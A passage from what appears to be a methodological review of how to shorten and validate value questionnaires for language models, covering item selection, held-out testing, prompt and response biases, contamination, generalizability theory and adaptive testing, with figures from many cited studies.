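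Across 11 tables of scores, Smola selects whole benchmarks and uses them to predict a model's scores on the others. Success is measured by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the training models' average. The method Smola recommends adds benchmarks one at a time so that every benchmark has a close substitute among those selected. It was significantly better than random selection in 16 of 32 comparisons and never significantly worse.

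Whether selection helped depended on how well the available scores showed which benchmarks predict which others. Another of Smola's methods maximises the $R^2$ expected from the estimated correlations. For five MMLU subjects, with scores from 5,452 models, the expected $R^2$ was .921 and the actual $R^2$ was .920. For a table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks with two-thirds of the scores missing, the expected $R^2$ was .756 and the actual $R^2$ was −.085. The negative value means that the selection predicted worse than the average, which an evaluator who reported only the expected $R^2$ would have missed.

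The selection method matters as well as the number of models. Bowyer and colleagues beat random selection with about 30 models by choosing questions that were informative about the overall score but overlapped little with one another. Their method was also more likely than competing ones to select the same questions from different training data, but it performed poorly with very few models. Part of its success comes from how it predicts the full score, which involves weighting the selected questions differently and accounting for combinations of answers. Value questionnaires usually average their items, so a short form may not get that part of the gain, and learning weights from 20 models would create another opportunity for overfitting.

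### New families, new kinds of test and newer models

Predictions are sometimes much less accurate for unseen model families. With five benchmarks, Smola's recommended method achieved an $R^2$ of .919 on MMLU when the held-out models were chosen at random and .899 when whole families were held out. On HELM Lite, a smaller table, $R^2$ fell from .719 to .382, below the .471 that random benchmark selection achieved on the same families. The family results are averages over only six families and have no confidence intervals, so this reversal may be due to chance.

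Smola also held out one kind of benchmark at a time and tried to predict scores on it from benchmarks selected without it. On a collection of tests for text-embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, prediction scored .668 with the selected benchmarks and .676 with random ones. On scores merged from nine leaderboards, it scored .284 with selected benchmarks and .283 with random ones. Selection did slightly better than random on MMLU (.901 against .886), where all subjects depend strongly on general ability. When the method was given the training models' scores on the held-out kind, prediction on the embedding tests rose to .707, though the method still couldn't select benchmarks of that kind.

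The criterion used to select items for a short form of a value questionnaire should cover every value the questionnaire measures. Items chosen to preserve benevolence and power scores may preserve security scores no better than randomly chosen items would.

Testing a selection on newer models can make it look better than it is. Smola used 30 older HELM Lite models to select five benchmarks, which achieved an $R^2$ of .718 on 61 newer models. But part of that $R^2$ came from detecting that the newer models differ from the older ones as a group. Measured against the newer models' own average, $R^2$ was .371. Evaluators of values should make the same correction, because if all new models score lower on power, a short form can predict their scores fairly well without distinguishing one new model from another.

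Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, avoid selecting on models' answers altogether. They had GPT-4o rate each item on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science, and then chose items that represent groups with similar demands. They tested the result on the 95 most recently released of 395 models. The comparison method fits item response theory to the 300 older models. The errors are in percentage points:

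| Items kept | Random | Fitted to older models | Selected by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.5% | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Selecting items by content clearly helped only with the smallest subset, about 70 items. The method fitted to older models fell behind random selection as the subsets grew. This seems to be mostly because it predicted new models' scores with parameters estimated from old ones, and probably less because of the items it chose. When Bean and colleagues used a simple weighted average to score items selected with the same statistical model, the errors were close to those of random selection.

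Bean and colleagues also applied their method to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, and tested it on six frontier models. Keeping 1% of the questions gave an average error of 3.5 points over ten runs, compared with 5.3 for random selection. They then released a list of the best-performing items for each subset size, apparently chosen by performance on the same six models. Anyone who uses that list should expect the average error on new models, not the error of the best run.

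### Why some selections carry over

Ling and colleagues propose a method that selects items using models' answers but still carries over to other models. A few "probe" models answer a large pool of items. The method then draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which the probe models' average scores are closest to their averages over the whole pool. On text benchmarks, the average error was 2.92 points, compared with 3.47 for random subsets. Ling and colleagues also report that error fell by an average of 21.8% when the models being evaluated came from different families, later dates or other score ranges.

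This probably works because the method only needs estimates of how easy the items are. The same items tend to be easy for similar models, so we can learn a lot about the rest from a few probe models. The correlations between items are much harder to estimate. With 20 unrelated models, a correlation of .25 has a 95% interval from −.22 to .62. If an item's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, its average rating from the same 20 models is accurate to about half a point. That is often enough on a six-point scale, where the average ratings of mild and demanding items can differ by several points.

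An evaluator can adapt this method to a value questionnaire by having experts choose acceptable pairs of items for each value, then keeping the pair whose ratings come closest to the models' full-scale scores for that value. This should prevent the short form from raising every model's power score. It doesn't ensure that the chosen items distinguish between the models, so the evaluator still has to test that.

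Random selection may also work less well for values than it did in the ability results. Two dimensions explain 90% of the variance in Smola's MMLU table, so almost any five subjects predict the others well. Values that conflict with one another are less interchangeable. Careful selection could therefore improve more on random selection for values, but it would require estimating more from far fewer models.

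### Sixty people and 103 items

*Designing the Ideal Political Identity Questionnaire Using Machine Learning and Ideology Scales* (Nikolić, Sergaš and Tkalčič), a study of people, shows how easily a small sample can be used for both selection and testing. Sixty people answered 103 items: the 30 moral foundations items, 36 on social dominance and authoritarianism, and 37 from the online quiz 8values. They also placed themselves on two scales, from liberal to conservative and from libertarian to authoritarian. The researchers used a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to find the items that best predicted these placements, and cut the questionnaire to 43 items.

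Even with 60 people, chance correlations can be large. If none of the 46 items considered for the liberal–conservative scale were related to it, the strongest correlation would still be about .32, positive or negative. Some of the items certainly are related to it, since the full moral foundations score correlated .73 with self-placement, but 60 people are too few to reliably distinguish the best items from merely good ones.

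Nikolić and colleagues checked their predictions with nested cross-validation, which separates fitting from testing, repeated with 20 random seeds. The selected items explained 45% and 47% of the variance in the two placements, compared with 47% and 43% for all the items. However, they chose the final items by averaging their importance over all rounds, so every participant influenced the choice. It is unclear whether the reported accuracy comes from items chosen anew in each round or from the final list, in which case it is too high.

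Nikolić and colleagues did their psychometric checks without a held-out sample. They calculated alpha (.91 and .92) and fitted a two-factor model using the same 60 people whose answers had selected the items. After seeing where the model fitted badly, they removed an item and allowed some similar items to have correlated errors. Its comparative fit index was still .707, while researchers usually look for at least .90. They acknowledge that such cut-offs can mislead, and that the items are optimised for this data set and may not suit other people. Their conclusion that the questionnaire is psychometrically valid is therefore premature.

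The participants were also alike. Most were young Serbians at or just out of university, and nobody chose the most conservative or most authoritarian answer, so the data can't show which items distinguish people at those extremes. A sample of twenty language models trained to be helpful would have the same problem with values such as power. It would also be a third the size, and some of the models would be closely related.

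### Items that stop separating models

A short form can pass every held-out test when it is made and still become less useful as models change. For example, if developers train newer models to endorse every plain statement about kindness, those items no longer distinguish between those models.

Shorter forms are more vulnerable to items that fail to distinguish between new models. Suppose a benevolence scale has four items with an average correlation of .31, and the short form keeps two. Its reliability is .47, and it correlates .86 with the full scale. If every new model then gives the top rating to one of the two kept items, only the other item distinguishes between them. Reliability falls to .31, and the correlation with the full scale falls to .73.

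Mandujano Reyes's data show that an item's usefulness can depend strongly on which models answer it. At the ability level of the median model, 44% of the items gave almost no information, compared with 88% at the level of the strongest model. Allowing for uncertainty in the items' difficulty reduces the 88% figure to 6.5%, so the exact amount is unreliable. But items still tend to give less information about the strongest models, because those models answer most of them correctly, and an item gives little information when a correct answer is nearly certain.

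Selection can make the problem worse if it favours items that divide current models most, because a small change in training may move all newer models to the same answer. It also tends to discard demanding items that almost every current model rejects, some of which might separate future models well.

The evaluator can look for this kind of overfitting in existing data by comparing the spread of each item's ratings in older and newer models. If the spread has narrowed more for the kept items than for the dropped ones, the selection probably depended on differences that are disappearing. It is then worth replacing one of the narrowing items with a more demanding one on the same topic, even if the new item separates the current models slightly less well.

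## Overfitting to prompts and to wording the models know

An evaluator who selects items under a single prompt takes a similar risk to one who selects them from a single model family. With only one prompt, nobody can tell whether models react to an item in general or only to the item as that prompt presents it. The selection will therefore keep some items that separate models well under that prompt and no other. Several parts of a prompt can cause this:

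| Part of the prompt | How it can mislead the selection |
|---|---|
| Option order | An item separates models only because some favour the first option |
| Scale direction | Items agree with each other only because some models favour high numbers |
| Persona | An item separates models as assistants but not when they play characters |
| Language | An item divides models in English, but its milder translation gets the top rating from all of them |
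| Answer format | An item works when models must write a number, but they give balanced answers in free text |
| Neighbouring items | Two items agree only because models answer one right after the other |

### Option order and scale direction

Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the option in the same position up to 91.67% of the time. Only averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt removed the bias. An evaluator who always lists the options in one order would count this position bias as part of the model's values.

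A preference for one end of the scale can distort scores just as badly. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models 29 scales and tasks about personality and risk-taking. Many of the scales include reversed items. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a normal item and "I keep my cool" a reversed one. They describe the rating that respondent $i$ gives item $j$ as

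$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's level on the trait, $b_i$ is a bias towards high or low ratings, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. $k_j$ is 1 for normal items and −1 for reversed ones, so the trait moves the two kinds of item in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction.

Average ratings of normal and reversed Big Five items correlated between −.69 and −.82 among 20,993 people, but between +.61 and +.81 among the models. Meyer and colleagues estimate that response bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variance between models and 9% to 16% of the variance between people.

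Item selection can make this bias look like a trait profile. Suppose a model is average on neuroticism ($\theta=3$ on a five-point scale) but rates everything one point too high. It gives 4 to both normal and reversed items, and the scoring rule turns each 4 on a reversed item into a 2. A short form with only normal items gives the model a score of 4, one with only reversed items gives it a 2, and one with equal numbers of both gives the correct 3.

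The figures may be too high for the largest current models. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and five of the 56 answered every item with the same number. The ten proprietary models showed less bias, though Meyer and colleagues still found positive correlations among them.

An evaluator can't run the same check on the PVQ or the MFQ, because neither has reversed items. High alphas aren't reassuring either. According to Didenko and colleagues' summary of the study, models reached alphas of .85 to .96 on scales whose items all ran in one direction, but around zero or below on balanced scales.

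Centring removes a bias that raises every rating equally, but not one that affects some items more than others. Averaging over the normal and reversed scales can cancel a bias towards high numbers. Suppose a model's real answer on a six-point scale is 4 and the bias adds one point. The model writes 5 on the normal scale. On the reversed scale its real answer is 3, so it writes 4, which the evaluator converts back to 3. The average of 5 and 3 is the correct 4. Averaging doesn't remove a tendency to agree, because that tendency shifts answers towards "very much like me" whichever number stands for it.

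### Roles, topics, languages and temperatures in GYROval

Didenko and colleagues' benchmark GYROval shows how much several such changes affect models' value scores. Each item describes a situation and offers two legitimate actions. The benchmark has two axes, one from obedient to emancipative values and the other from sacred to secular values, and a model's score is the share of its answers that are emancipative or secular. The 224 items cover every combination of seven topics, four roles and eight narrower values. In the four roles, the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf, or judges another person's behaviour. Twenty models answered in English at temperature zero, and eleven of them also answered in Russian and at their developers' recommended temperature.

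The table shows how well model rankings agreed between conditions. Different topics and roles use different items, so even perfectly stable models would not reach a correlation of 1 across topics or roles. Didenko and colleagues estimated the correlations such models would reach.

| What changed | Emancipative axis | Stable models | Secular axis | Stable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | .97 | 1.00 | .99 | 1.00 |
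| Language | .90 | 1.00 | .79 | 1.00 |
| Topic | .59 | .69 | .41 | .44 |
| Role | .65 | .80 | .35 | .56 |

Relative to the largest change possible, role changed the ranking most. On the emancipative axis, T-lite ranked 19th of 20 models in one role and fourth in another, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. On average, models chose the emancipative or secular action more often when judging others (80% of the time) than when acting as agents (57%).

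Role and topic matter for item selection, though they change the question itself and so aren't strictly prompt variants. Keeping only GYROval's judging items would raise the average score from .66 to .80, so a short form should keep the long form's mix of roles and topics.

GYROval provides little evidence about the effect of option order. Didenko and colleagues used one prompt template and a fixed option order, after a pilot whose size they did not record showed no substantial effect. A script could identify the emancipative or secular option in 141 items, and that option came second in 129 of them. A model that prefers the second option would therefore look more emancipative and more secular than it is. This bias would be present in every role, language and temperature, so it would also make the rankings look more stable. Asking every item once in each order would have taken 9,000 calls.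 The English run took 148,500 because each model answered every item 30 or 50 times, although the median model repeated its answer about 99.5% of the time.

### Short and long answers

Changing the answer format may affect value profiles more than changing the language does. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) compared short and long answers from five families of small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the short answers, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each action linked to a set of values. The researchers used TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games, to estimate which of 301 values the models tended to favour. For the long answers, they told the models to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on their most preferred values. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and a value scored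 higher the earlier it appeared.

The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, probably in part because winning a choice differs from appearing early in a list. The scoring can't explain why long answers of different lengths also disagreed, because Nair and Wang scored those in the same way. Preferences from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched preferences from five. They also found that training the models to follow instructions and human preferences improved consistency only modestly. Larger models may be more consistent.

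Didenko and colleagues report a similar result from STONIC, another value benchmark. Within the same model, the median rank correlation between PVQ-40 answers and free-text answers about concrete situations was .04. An evaluator who selects items by their numerical ratings therefore has no reason to expect those items to give the same profile in free text.

### Dividing the calls between items and prompts

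Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variance in scores among its sources. It extends the earlier formula for behavioural tasks to two sources of error that an evaluator can reduce separately. If every model answers $n_i$ items under each of $n_p$ prompts, the reliability of its average score is

$$\rho=\frac{V_m}{V_m+\dfrac{V_{mi}}{n_i}+\dfrac{V_{mp}}{n_p}+\dfrac{V_{res}}{n_i n_p}}$$

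$V_m$ is the variance between models in their general level on the value. $V_{mi}$ is the variance from models reacting differently to particular items, and $V_{mp}$ is the equivalent for prompts. $V_{res}$ covers the rest, including random noise and reactions specific to one combination of item and prompt. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, uses a coefficient of the same form to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions or more models.

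Take invented variances of 1, .6, .6 and 1.2, in that order, and a budget of six calls per model:

| Items | Prompts | Denominator | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 + .1 + .6 + .2 | .53 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 + .2 + .3 + .2 | .59 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 + .3 + .2 + .2 | .59 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 + .6 + .1 + .2 | .53 |

Dropping half the items makes the measurement more reliable here if the evaluator uses the saved calls to run the remaining items under a second prompt. Under one prompt, even an unlimited number of items couldn't raise the reliability above 1/1.6, or .63, because adding items doesn't remove a model's reaction to the prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks that use language models as judges. If a judge favours certain systems, it helps to add judges, not items.

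Shortening doesn't always pay. Suppose models react strongly to particular items ($V_{mi}=1.2$) and hardly at all to particular prompts ($V_{mp}=.2$). Six items under one prompt now give a reliability of .63, and three items under two prompts give .59. For a fixed number of calls, the best ratio of items to prompts is

$$\frac{n_i}{n_p}=\frac{V_{mi}}{V_{mp}}$$

which is 6 in this case and 1 in the first. The formula also treats items as interchangeable. If three items can't cover the topics of universalism, a second prompt won't bring the missing topic back. And an evaluator who puts the whole questionnaire into one call saves only a few tokens by dropping items, so shortening pays for few extra prompts.

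If an evaluator reports score levels instead of ranking models, shifts that affect all models equally also count as error. Generalizability theory therefore has separate coefficients for rankings and levels, which *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) explains. If the prompt shifts shared by all models have a variance of .6, the coefficient for levels is .40 with six items under one prompt and .50 with three items under two prompts, ignoring differences between items.

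### What the variances look like in practice

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) measured these variances for models' preferences about their own treatment. The study asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or losing memory between conversations, in five formats. For example, one format asks the model to choose between two outcomes, and another asks how many points it would give up to avoid an outcome. Three models gave too few usable answers, so the main analysis covers the other five.

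About 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's ranking of outcomes from another's depended on the format. The five formats together gave a reliability of .35, and Hung calculates that reaching .80 would take about 38 formats. By the same calculation, a single format would have a reliability of about .10. Paraphrases of a PVQ item should give much higher reliability, because they differ far less than Hung's formats do, and values may be more stable than preferences about shutdown. But his result shows that a model's profile can change when an evaluator moves from ratings to choices or trade-offs.

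Estimates from so few models are also very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated a reliability of .25 for a combined safety score from five models, with a 95% interval from 0 to .88. Intervals this wide are too imprecise for choosing an exact ratio of items to prompts, so a reasonable default is to use at least two or three prompts. The pilot study should also repeat some identical calls, because with only one run per item and prompt, an evaluator can't separate random noise from a model's reaction to that combination.

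The variances should come from the short form itself where possible. *Does the Length of a Questionnaire Matter?* applied the theory to personality scales for people and found that the sources of variance differed with scale length.

### The number of items is part of the prompt

If all the items share one context, removing half of them also changes the prompt for the other half. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, measured how much this can matter. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, each in a new context. When they increased the batch from one item to 20, GPT-4's scores moved towards the socially desirable end of every trait:

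| Trait | 1 item per context | 20 items per context |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

The average shift is 1.20 human standard deviations. All eight models that Salecha and colleagues compared shifted in the same direction, by .18 to 1.06 human standard deviations, when the batch grew from one item to ten.

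A likely cause is that several items together reveal the purpose of the questions. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 what the survey was shifted its answers to single items about as much as asking five items at once did. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference. Reversing all the items cut the shift by about half, so a tendency to agree can't be the whole explanation.

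These results may also help explain why Meyer and colleagues found so little variation in traits. They asked every item in a fresh context, and GPT-4's scores were also mostly close to the midpoint when Salecha and colleagues asked one item at a time. Asking one item per call prevents neighbouring items from influencing the answers, but those answers may measure the trait poorly.

How much shortening a questionnaire changes the shift depends on both its original and new lengths. GPT-4's average shift was .71 points with ten items and .82 with 20, so most of it had happened by the tenth item. Cutting the PVQ40 to 20 items in one context may therefore change the shift little. Comparing 40 items in one context with a two-item short form, or with items asked one per call, is much riskier. These results come from 2023 models answering a personality questionnaire, and the curve may differ for current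 models or for values. However, Salecha and colleagues expect similar effects in other well-known questionnaires, and they found the largest shifts in the larger and more recent models of the time.

An evaluator can measure the effect by scoring the kept items twice, once from a run of the long form and once from a run of the short form. Suppose a model scores 5.2 on benevolence on the long form, and the kept items average 5.3 in that run but 4.9 when the model answers them alone. Choosing these items raised the score by .1, and removing the other items lowered it by .4. A fixed introduction that always states the purpose of the questionnaire might prevent that drop, but choosing different items wouldn't. Dropping items can also leave two benevolence items side by side, so it helps to shuffle the items in every run.

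### Questionnaires that models have seen before

Models may recognise a questionnaire itself as well as its purpose. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models' knowledge of the PVQ-40, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the BFI-44 and a questionnaire on dark personality traits. The figures are averages over the four questionnaires.

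| Test | Average model | GPT-5 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite an item from its number (similarity to the original) | .31 | .56 | .32 for a mere definition of the construct |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword (share correct) | .39 | .79 | No clear baseline |
| Name the construct an item measures ($F_1$) | .94 | 1.00 | .20 for guessing on the BFI-44 |
| Give the score for each answer option (error in points) | .44 | .01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
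| Answer so as to reach a target score (error in points) | .45 | .10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

Han and colleagues conclude that models have memorised the items and the scoring rules. The evidence is strong for GPT-5 but weaker for the average model, which reproduces items no better than someone who knows only what each construct means. The last three tests also don't require memorisation. A model that was never trained on the PVQ can infer that an item about having a good time measures hedonism and that "very much like me" gets the highest score. Some keywords are easy to guess, and even a model near the bottom of the group fills in 41% of the keywords on the PVQ-40.

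On average, GPT-5 scored within about a tenth of a point of the target in the target-score test, which shows that a model can produce a desired profile when asked. The test does not show that models do this unasked, but it would still be unwise to rely on their not knowing the questionnaire as a safeguard.

Shortening doesn't reduce this problem, because the kept items are as public as the dropped ones. Selection could make it worse. If a model has a fixed answer to an item it has memorized, that answer will hardly change between prompts, and a method that selects for stable answers will keep the item. An evaluator can use the keyword test to check whether models complete the kept items more often than the dropped ones, which takes only 40 calls per model for the PVQ-40.

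### Rewording the items

It is uncertain how much rewording the items helps. When Salecha and colleagues paraphrased personality items, the shift towards desirable answers barely changed, presumably because the items were still recognisable as personality items. Song and colleagues rewrote items more drastically to describe concrete behaviour, which made them harder to recognise but also narrower.

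Rewording can also add error. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and Ahmad on ten survey items about values. For the least stable item, the ratio of noise to real differences between models was 1.45 when reworded and .95 in the original wording. GYROval avoids known items by using new scenarios, so it has no human data to compare its scores with.

The further a rewording departs from the original item, the more new evidence it needs. Replacing "It is important to her to have a good time" with "Having a good time matters to her" keeps the meaning, so an evaluator can treat the two as prompt variants and average over them. Replacing it with a story about someone who leaves work early for a party creates a new item, which needs expert ratings, a check that it still groups with the other hedonism items, and answers from people if anyone will compare models with human data. A form made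 of such items is no longer a short form of the PVQ. In either case, it makes sense to keep the original wording among the variants, because it is the only direct link to published human scores.

Some changes look like rewording but alter the moral question. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and, for example, turned the strangers who would benefit into the decision-maker's family. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. People changed their judgements too, so a good questionnaire should register such shifts, which averaging over the versions would hide. Sauter and Schirmer averaged only over changes that shouldn't matter. They asked each dilemma 60 times, using three question forms and two option orders, with ten repetitions of each combination in separate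 sessions.

### Testing on prompts that played no part in selection

When an evaluator uses the same prompt for both forms, some of the agreement between them comes from the models' reaction to that prompt, which affects both scores alike. With the invented variances of 1, .6, .6 and 1.2, a three-item form taken from a six-item scale would correlate .93 with the full scale under the same prompt, but only .54 if the two forms used different prompts.

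The fairest comparison is between the short form under new prompts and the long form averaged over many prompts. With the same variances, three items correlate .71 with that average under one prompt and .80 under two. The full six-item scale reaches only .76 with a single prompt.

The evaluator can combine this test with the test on held-out model families. The evaluator then selects items using only some of the models and prompts, and compares the errors in four groups of answers. The figures below are invented and show the average difference, in points, from the long form.

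| | Prompts used for selection | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Models used for selection | .20 | .40 |
| New models | .25 | .50 |

In this example, new prompts raise the error much more than new models do, so the evaluator should reselect the items under a wider range of prompts before paying to test more models. The evaluator should report the .50 figure, since future users will usually have both new models and their own prompts. The evaluator should also run the same test on random forms built under the same content rules, because their errors may rise just as much and the selected form may still be better.

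Some prompt variants are as closely related as models from one family. If an evaluator combines six introductions with six answer formats, a held-out combination shares its introduction with some of the selection prompts and its format with others. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), which studies measurements taken from models' internal activity, found a reliability of .63 when it treated 36 such prompts as independent, but only .26 when it accounted for their shared parts. The evaluator should therefore hold out every combination that uses a chosen introduction or a chosen answer format, so that neither appears in the selection prompts. For option order, a scale has only two natural directions and every user can run both, so it is better to average over them from the start than to hold one out.

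## Fixed, rotating and adaptive forms, and when to validate again

A fixed short form leaves out the same items every time, so the evaluator never learns how new models would have answered them. Rotating and adaptive designs also save calls but can draw on the whole item pool. A rotating design uses a different part of the pool in each run, while in an adaptive test the choice of each item depends on the model's earlier answers.

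### Rotating forms

Suppose a scale has six items and the evaluator can afford six calls per model, spread over three prompts. A fixed form asks the same two items under every prompt. A rotating form asks items 1 and 2 under the first prompt, 3 and 4 under the second, and 5 and 6 under the third. With the invented variances from the previous section (1 between models, .6 for reactions to items, .6 for reactions to prompts and 1.2 for the rest), the fixed form has a reliability of .59. For the rotating form it is

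$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{.6}{6}+\dfrac{.6}{3}+\dfrac{1.2}{6}}=.67$$

The gain from rotation requires nothing extra, because a model's reactions to particular items average out over six items instead of two. Rotation also keeps every topic of a broad value, such as universalism, in the questionnaire.

These benefits depend on each model completing the whole rotation. Suppose the average ratings of the six items have a standard deviation of one point, and two models with identical values each answer two randomly drawn items. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of about .8 points, just because some items are milder than others. The evaluator can remove most of this by estimating the items' mildness and the models' levels together:

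$$x_{mj}=\theta_m+d_j+e_{mj}$$

Here $x_{mj}$ is model $m$'s rating of item $j$, $\theta_m$ is the model's level, $d_j$ is how far the item's ratings tend to lie above or below the average, and $e_{mj}$ is everything else. Ordinary least squares can fit this equation to incomplete data as long as enough models share items, but it can't remove a model's own reaction to the two items it got. After one run, a rotating form therefore measures a single model no better than two average fixed items would. It does slightly worse, because each $d_j$ is also an estimate.

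A developer who tests 200 checkpoints can use a rotating form to follow the overall trend on all the items. Rotation will also eventually reveal a fault that affects only items a fixed form would have dropped. A fixed form is better for comparing one checkpoint with the next, because the items stay the same and so can't cause a change in the score.

Psychologists mostly use rotation to study groups. In *Using SAPA to study the structure of 6600 personality and ability items*, Revelle and Condon (2018) took complete answers to 70 personality items and kept a random 15 from each person, in samples of 2,000 people. They report that this rotation gave better reliability and validity than giving everyone the same 15 items, three per trait. The correlations between traits stayed stable even though each pair of items had answers from only about 90 people per sample.

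Their method calculates those correlations from the covariances between items, without scoring individuals. It also needs many respondents. Sibley and colleagues gave each of 2,947 students a random 66% of 1,012 items, so nearly 1,300 students answered any given pair. If 25 models each answered a random half of a questionnaire, only about six would answer any given pair, far too few to estimate a correlation.

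### One cycle of an adaptive test

An adaptive test needs a pool of items whose item response theory parameters, sharpness $a$ and level $b$, are already known. Suppose every item has $a=1.5$ and the starting estimate of the model's level is 0, the average.

1. The computer picks the item that gives the most information at level 0, which is one with $b=0$.
2. The model agrees with it.
3. The computer combines this answer with its starting assumption and raises its estimate to .49.
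4. It picks the most informative remaining item at that level, one with $b=.5$. Items with $b=-1$ or $b=2$ would give only about a third as much information.
5. The model disagrees, the estimate falls to .13, and the search for the next item begins.

An adaptive test ends after a set number of items or when the standard error is small enough. Each well-matched item here gives .56 units of information, so reaching a standard error of .3 takes about 20 items. A six-item scale gives at most 3.4 units, for a standard error of .54, even if every item matches the model perfectly. An adaptive PVQ40 would have to estimate ten levels from about four items each, so it would run out of items long before choosing between them could help.

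Safety benchmarks have much larger pools of items. Spagliardi and colleagues compared adaptive tests with fixed and random subsets. The table shows each method's rank correlation with the full benchmark across ten held-out models. The fixed subsets are those chosen to reduce standard errors, without difficulty bands.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
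| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | .91 | .88 | .73 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 38 | .94 | .95 | .93 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | .91 | .87 | .78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | .91 | .90 | .75 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | .90 | .90 | .92 |

Adaptive selection clearly beats random selection in three of the five rows, but a good fixed subset gives most of that benefit. Adaptive selection's advantage over random selection also shrinks as tests get longer. On ability benchmarks, *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports that adaptive selection reduced the average error in models' ranks by 9.9 places with ten items and by 0.8 with 500.

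Spagliardi and colleagues recommend running the full benchmark when it has few items or when the evaluation happens only once, because estimating the item parameters may take more work than the adaptive test saves. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) adds that a pool of items with known parameters may not exist for new or safety-critical tests. Its method keeps all the items and stops collecting answers during the evaluation once there are enough. This seems to suit value questionnaires better, because if a model gives an item the same rating five times in a row, another 15 answers are probably unnecessary.

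*So many questions, so little time* (Montgomery and Rossiter, 2020) proposes adaptive tests for opinion surveys, where long questionnaires are expensive and can make people's answers less informative. Only the expense matters for a model that answers each item in a separate call.

### Adaptive tests of models' values

The most detailed adaptive test of model values generates new items instead of choosing them from a questionnaire. *Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on social bias, ethics and toxicity. A program estimates each model's level from its answers so far, and a fine-tuned language model then writes items of roughly matching difficulty. All eight models answer the new items, the program updates its estimates, and the cycle repeats ten times. Each model's score is based on about 150 items.

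The choice of method can reverse a model's ranking. For social bias, Llama 2 7B scored worst of the eight models on a fixed set of items and best on the generated ones. An ordinary adaptive test that drew on existing items put it in between. To decide which method to trust, Jiang and colleagues compared the scores with public safety leaderboards. They rescale correlations to run from 0 to 1, so .5 means no relationship. The generated test reached .95, the ordinary adaptive test .41 and the fixed set .30. If that rescaling applies here, .95 corresponds to a correlation of .89, with a wide 95% interval (about .50 to .98) because there are only eight models.

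Most of the improvement apparently came from better estimation rather than from the new items. Averaged over all comparisons, the full method scored .88, a version that estimated levels the same way but used existing items scored .86, and an ordinary adaptive test scored .76. But the existing pool had about 5,000 items for each type of problem, so this result is weak evidence about a questionnaire with 40. The test also scores each answer as conforming to human values or not, which makes it closer to an ability test than to a profile of ten values that can all be legitimate.

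Two other projects generate new questions because existing ones don't separate models. *AdAEM* argues that generic or outdated questions capture only the safety values that models share. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a fixed benchmark gave four very different models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, nearly the same value scores, while the project's generated questions separated them. This separation doesn't show that the new scores are right, since questions can also separate models by how they handle unusual wording. None of these three projects selects items adaptively from an established value questionnaire.

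### Putting short scores on the long form's scale

A short form with milder items gives higher scores, so an evaluator who wants to compare new results with old ones has to convert them. The simplest way is to give both forms to the same models and match the mean and standard deviation:

$$x_{\text{linked}}=\bar L+\frac{s_L}{s_S}\,(x-\bar S)$$

$\bar L$ and $s_L$ are the mean and standard deviation of the models' long scores, and $\bar S$ and $s_S$ those of their short scores. Suppose 25 models average 4.8 on the long benevolence scale with a standard deviation of .5, and 5.2 on the short one with a standard deviation of .4. A new model that scores 5.6 on the short form is one standard deviation above average, so its linked score is

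$$4.8+\frac{.5}{.4}\,(5.6-5.2)=5.3$$

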